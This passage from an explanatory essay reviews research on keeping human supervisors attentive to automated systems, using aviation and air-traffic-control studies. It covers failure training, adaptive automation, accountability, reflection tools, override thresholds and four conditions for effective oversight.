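Skitka's research with students showed that telling people an automated system can fail does little to make them check it. Seeing the system fail has a stronger effect, so trainers can make it fail on purpose.

### Training with failures

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this kind of training on 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded for not following the procedure. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which ran automatically but sometimes developed a fault, such as a leaking valve. An aid raised the alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking to reveal tank levels and flow rates, which disappeared after ten seconds.

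All the students first learned to find and fix faults by hand, and the experimenters warned them that the aid could fail. During practice, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for one group but missed two of the ten for the other. The experimenters told the second group which faults they had detected.

Everyone then supervised the system for 100 minutes. The aid dealt correctly with nine faults and missed the tenth. Among students who had received only the warning, 80 per cent failed to respond before conditions became critical, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced misses. The groups were small, so these figures probably represent eight out of ten people and two out of eleven, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

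When the aid missed another fault later in the session, only 22 per cent of the students who had received just the warning overlooked it. They had apparently learned about as much from one real miss as the others had from the training. The training is therefore most useful for the first failure, which in a control room could be fatal.

The training helped only with the kind of failure the students had practised. For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and about three quarters of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Most of them had not looked at all the readings they needed, but a fifth had looked at every one and followed the aid anyway. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern. Students who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did no more checking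 when the aid raised no alarm. Training therefore has to include missed alarms as well as wrong advice.

It is unclear how long the benefit lasts. The students trained and took the test on the same day, and the aid failed about as often in the test as it had in training. A pilot might wait ten years between a simulated failure and a real one. Trainers also risk creating too much distrust, because a trainee who sees a machine fail in a fifth of cases may expect the same failure rate from one that almost never fails.

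### Returning the task to the supervisor

Another remedy for inattention is to give people some of the work back. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using a flight simulation similar to the one in the 1993 experiment on complacency. Over three 30-minute sessions, participants did two tasks by hand while automation monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took it over. The control groups left the task to the automation throughout.

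All the groups caught few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did the task manually for ten minutes caught significantly more afterwards. This remedy takes little time and also gives people a little practice. But the experiment continued for only about 40 minutes after the manual work, so it does not show how often a supervisor on an eight-hour shift would need to do the task manually.

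*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio et al., 2019) describes an attempt to return work to controllers when their attention fell. Fourteen Italian controllers each supervised two 45-minute simulations of traffic around Munich airport. In one, the automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, software calculated a vigilance score from brain activity measured by electrodes on the scalp.

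Every five minutes, the software used this score to set the level of automation. If vigilance had been low, the controllers had to do more by hand, including resolving conflicts. The screen also highlighted aircraft they had neglected, according to an eye tracker, and displayed questions about the traffic. When vigilance recovered, the software automated these tasks again.

| Measure | Fixed automation | Adaptive automation |
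|---|---|---|
| Fall in vigilance score from the first five minutes to the last | 49.9 per cent | 21.4 per cent |
| Share of time with low vigilance | 60 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Average workload rating | 38 | 43 |

The controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner with adaptive automation. The difference in workload could have been due to chance.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the same score both triggered the change in automation and measured its success. To calibrate the score, the researchers treated the first five minutes of a monotonous session as a period of high vigilance. The controllers had answered two questions about the traffic during those minutes. The adaptive system also asked questions, so answering them may partly explain why the score rose.

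The researchers also did not measure whether the controllers caught more problems. They acknowledge that they did not test a system that returned work at random times, which would have shown whether the brain signals were useful. The 1996 experiment suggests that a fixed schedule might be enough. Four of the ten researchers worked for the company BrainSigns, and the team used an algorithm that some of its members had patented, so an independent test would be valuable.

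The design is risky because, at the lower level, the software stopped resolving conflicts automatically, so controllers became responsible for conflicts just after the system had classified them as inattentive. Returning routine tasks first and keeping automatic conflict resolution as a backup would be safer.

### Making people accountable

People who expect to explain a decision have a reason to check it first. In the accountability experiment described earlier, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, people made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for overall performance or accuracy. Jovchevski and colleagues note that accountability for the tracking task did not have this benefit. Participants accountable for tracking or for nothing made more errors than those accountable for overall performance or accuracy.

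The attentional account of complacency explains this well. Tracking already took most of the participants' attention, and being held accountable for it gave them even less reason to look at the gauges. A control centre that judges its staff mainly on delays could have the same effect.

Professionals may be harder to influence this way. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable in a simulator had no significant effect on their performance, although pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported a similar link between feeling accountable and checking among both students and pilots. But conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so these links do not show that an employer can make people feel accountable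 by announcing a review.

Accountability may matter more when an aid is less reliable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students used an aid in a simulated combat identification task. Students whose aid was 60 per cent reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80 per cent reliable, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable.

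In Skitka's simulations, the gauges were always right, so people who checked them could be sure of the answer, but a real supervisor may check everything and still be unsure. Accountability for the outcome then increases the penalty for a mistake without making the mistake easier to avoid. Even if an employer blames both errors equally, the added penalty can make a supervisor too reluctant to intervene, as the threshold formula showed.

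Accountability may also lead people to choose whatever they think the person judging them prefers. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability often leads to more effort and better decisions, but they cite research in which anticipating a third party's preferences made decisions worse. If controllers expect their managers to side with the software, accountability could make them agree with it more often.

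An employer can reduce this risk by judging supervisors on whether they looked at the right evidence and responded sensibly to it, so that those who did have nothing to fear from a decision that turns out badly. This is a proposal that the 2000 experiment did not test. The experiment varied which part of the work people had to account for, but did not compare judging them on their reasoning with judging them on results.

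### Reflection machines

A reflection machine is software that questions a user about an automated recommendation before the user acts on it. It might ask a doctor why the system made its recommendation, point out inconsistent data, or suggest considering a less likely diagnosis. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend such tools to stop people from deferring to a machine without thinking. They also recommend "defeaters", which display evidence against a recommendation, such as a laboratory result that fits a different disease.

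There is little evidence so far on whether reflection machines prevent errors. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research from 2025 suggesting that such tools can strengthen users' critical abilities, and mention early work in medicine and public safety. They give no figures comparing how often people follow wrong advice with and without a reflection machine. A trial would need to measure both this and how often users reject correct advice, because persistent questioning could lead a doctor to abandon a good decision.

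The idea is also unsuited to urgent decisions, because a controller with 30 seconds to act has no time for a discussion. Users may also learn to type a stock answer, as programmers learn to approve an agent's requests without reading them. Jovchevski and colleagues accept both objections. They would use the tools only where there is time to reflect, and they think unpredictable follow-up questions could keep people engaged.

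Intervention also depends on which decisions users must justify. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that requiring people to justify every departure from a system's advice makes disagreement burdensome, even if they officially have the final say. This requirement works like the fixed penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Suppose wrongly following the advice and wrongly rejecting it each do 1 unit of harm, and the effort of writing a justification counts as 0.5 units. If only departures need a justification, the user will disagree only when the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds 75 per cent. If agreement needs one too, the effort is the same either way and the threshold returns to 50 per cent.

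This solution works for separate decisions, such as diagnoses or loan applications. A supervisor who watches a machine continuously decides thousands of times a day not to intervene, and cannot justify each decision. An employer could instead ask for a short explanation after a sample of alerts, whether or not the supervisor acted on them.

### Making it easier to act on a doubt

Supervisors who already doubt the machine need an agreement in advance on when to intervene, so that they don't have to decide under pressure how much doubt is enough. Such an agreement can also shift the burden of explanation onto those who don't intervene. For example, crews must abandon an unprepared landing at 1,000 feet, so a pilot who continues has to explain why they broke procedure. The rule that pilots must follow a TCAS resolution advisory (RA) works similarly.

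Crews don't always follow such rules. The crews at Amsterdam and San Francisco both continued their approaches when their airlines' rules required a go-around. These accidents show that following the rule would have helped, but they don't show how many other crews intervened because of it. Fixed thresholds also work better for problems that people can define beforehand, such as an aircraft's height and speed, than for a vague sense that software is behaving oddly.

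Supervisors also need to know that they have the authority to override the machine. The controllers in NASA's simulation had this authority and a command for blocking the software, but two of them used the command often and three rarely. Permission alone will not produce a consistent standard for when to override. Training could use recorded cases to show when managers would expect an override, including cases where the override turned out to be unnecessary.

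Another proposal is to protect people whose reasonable overrides turn out badly. Aviation's just culture principle partly does this, although prosecutors can still bring charges. The threshold formula shows why the protection should cover both wrong interventions and missed ones. The table uses the earlier example, in which a wrong intervention does 1 unit of harm, a missed one does 9, and either brings 5 units of blame.

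| Errors protected from blame | Probability needed to intervene |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Wrong interventions only | 0.07 |
| Both | 0.10 |

Without protection from blame, the supervisor is too reluctant to intervene. With protection only for wrong interventions, the supervisor intervenes slightly too readily, because only waiting can then lead to blame. Protecting both wrong interventions and wrong decisions to wait brings the threshold for intervening back to the level that minimises harm. This result comes from the formula and its invented numbers. In practice, managers would still have to distinguish reasonable errors from careless ones, using only what the supervisor could have known at the time.

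Employers and designers can also give controllers an option between doing nothing and taking over completely. A partial intervention, such as slowing a machine down, might do little harm if the machine was right but prevent only half the harm if it was wrong.

| Supervisor's choice | Harm if the machine is right | Harm if the machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0 | 1 |
| Intervene partially | 0.2 | 0.5 |
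| Override it completely | 1 | 0 |

With these numbers, the supervisor should leave the machine alone when the chance that it is wrong is below about 29 per cent, and override it completely when the chance is above about 62 per cent. Between those two figures, the partial intervention has the lowest expected harm. Without that option, a supervisor who puts the chance of a fault at 40 per cent should do nothing.

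Controllers in the MAHALO trials could intervene partially by making small adjustments, whereas the NASA blocking command stopped every message from the software to an aircraft. If the command had stopped only the disputed turn, controllers would have given up less with each override. But partial interventions can tempt people to compromise when they should act decisively, and a small change to an aircraft's path may not solve the problem.

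### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person can reliably reduce a system's risks only if four conditions hold. The person needs causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does or its effects. They need to understand the situation well enough to recognise the risk and know what would reduce it. They need self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive and carry out a decision. They also need fitting intentions, meaning they must want to reduce the risk.

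The table applies these conditions to a controller supervising one sector, where software turns aircraft automatically unless the controller blocks it.

| Condition | What the controller needs | How the post could fail to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A command that stops the turn in time, and a working radio to give another instruction | The command takes effect only after the aircraft has begun to turn |
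| Knowledge | A view of the planned turn and nearby traffic, and an understanding of the software's weaknesses | The screen shows an alert but not what the software intends to do |
| Self-control | Enough alertness and time to decide and act | The controller watches for hours with nothing to do, or has to cover a second workstation |
| Fitting intentions | A stronger wish to keep aircraft apart than to avoid criticism | Managers investigate every override but ignore missed ones that did no harm |

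A post that meets only three of the four conditions can still fail. If a controller met each condition 90 per cent of the time, and the lapses were unrelated, all four would hold together only about 66 per cent of the time. Improving one condition does little if another is missing. The controller on duty during the Überlingen collision had strong reason to keep the aircraft apart, but did not know that TCAS had instructed the Tupolev to climb. More authority or protection from blame would not have provided that information.

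Sterz and colleagues developed these conditions as a definition, drawing on work in philosophy, law, psychology and computer science. They have not shown in an experiment that jobs designed this way have fewer accidents. Words such as "sufficient" and "suitable" also leave open how much power or knowledge is enough. The definition is most useful for finding what a particular job lacks.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. If so, a company that creates a job in which nobody could stay attentive cannot fairly blame whoever holds it for a lapse. This supports the earlier distinction between a driver whose mind wanders and one who chooses to look at a screen.

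### The cost of more overrides

A supervisor who intervenes more often will usually make more wrong interventions too. In the earlier example, the machine is wrong in ten of every 1,000 cases, and the supervisor suspects a fault in nine of those ten and in 99 of the other 990. A supervisor who acted on every suspicion would intervene correctly nine times and wrongly 99 times.

| Supervisor | Justified interventions | Wrong interventions |
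|---|---|---|
| Acts on a third of suspicions | 3 | 33 |
| Acts on every suspicion | 9 | 99 |
| Acts on every suspicion, with a display that removes two thirds of the false ones | 9 | 33 |

Encouraging the supervisor to act on every suspicion stops six more faults but causes 66 more wrong interventions, or 11 for each extra fault stopped. That is worthwhile only if a missed intervention does more than 11 times as much harm as a wrong one. The better display stops the same six faults without causing more wrong interventions. Better information makes suspicions more accurate, whereas authority and protection from blame mainly make people more willing to act on them.

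Remedies for inattention also have drawbacks. While the aid was silent, the students who had experienced missed alarms looked at about 19 readings a minute, about a third more than the 14 for the others. This extra checking is a good use of spare time in a quiet control room, but in a busy one it takes attention from other work, and extra overrides add to the load.
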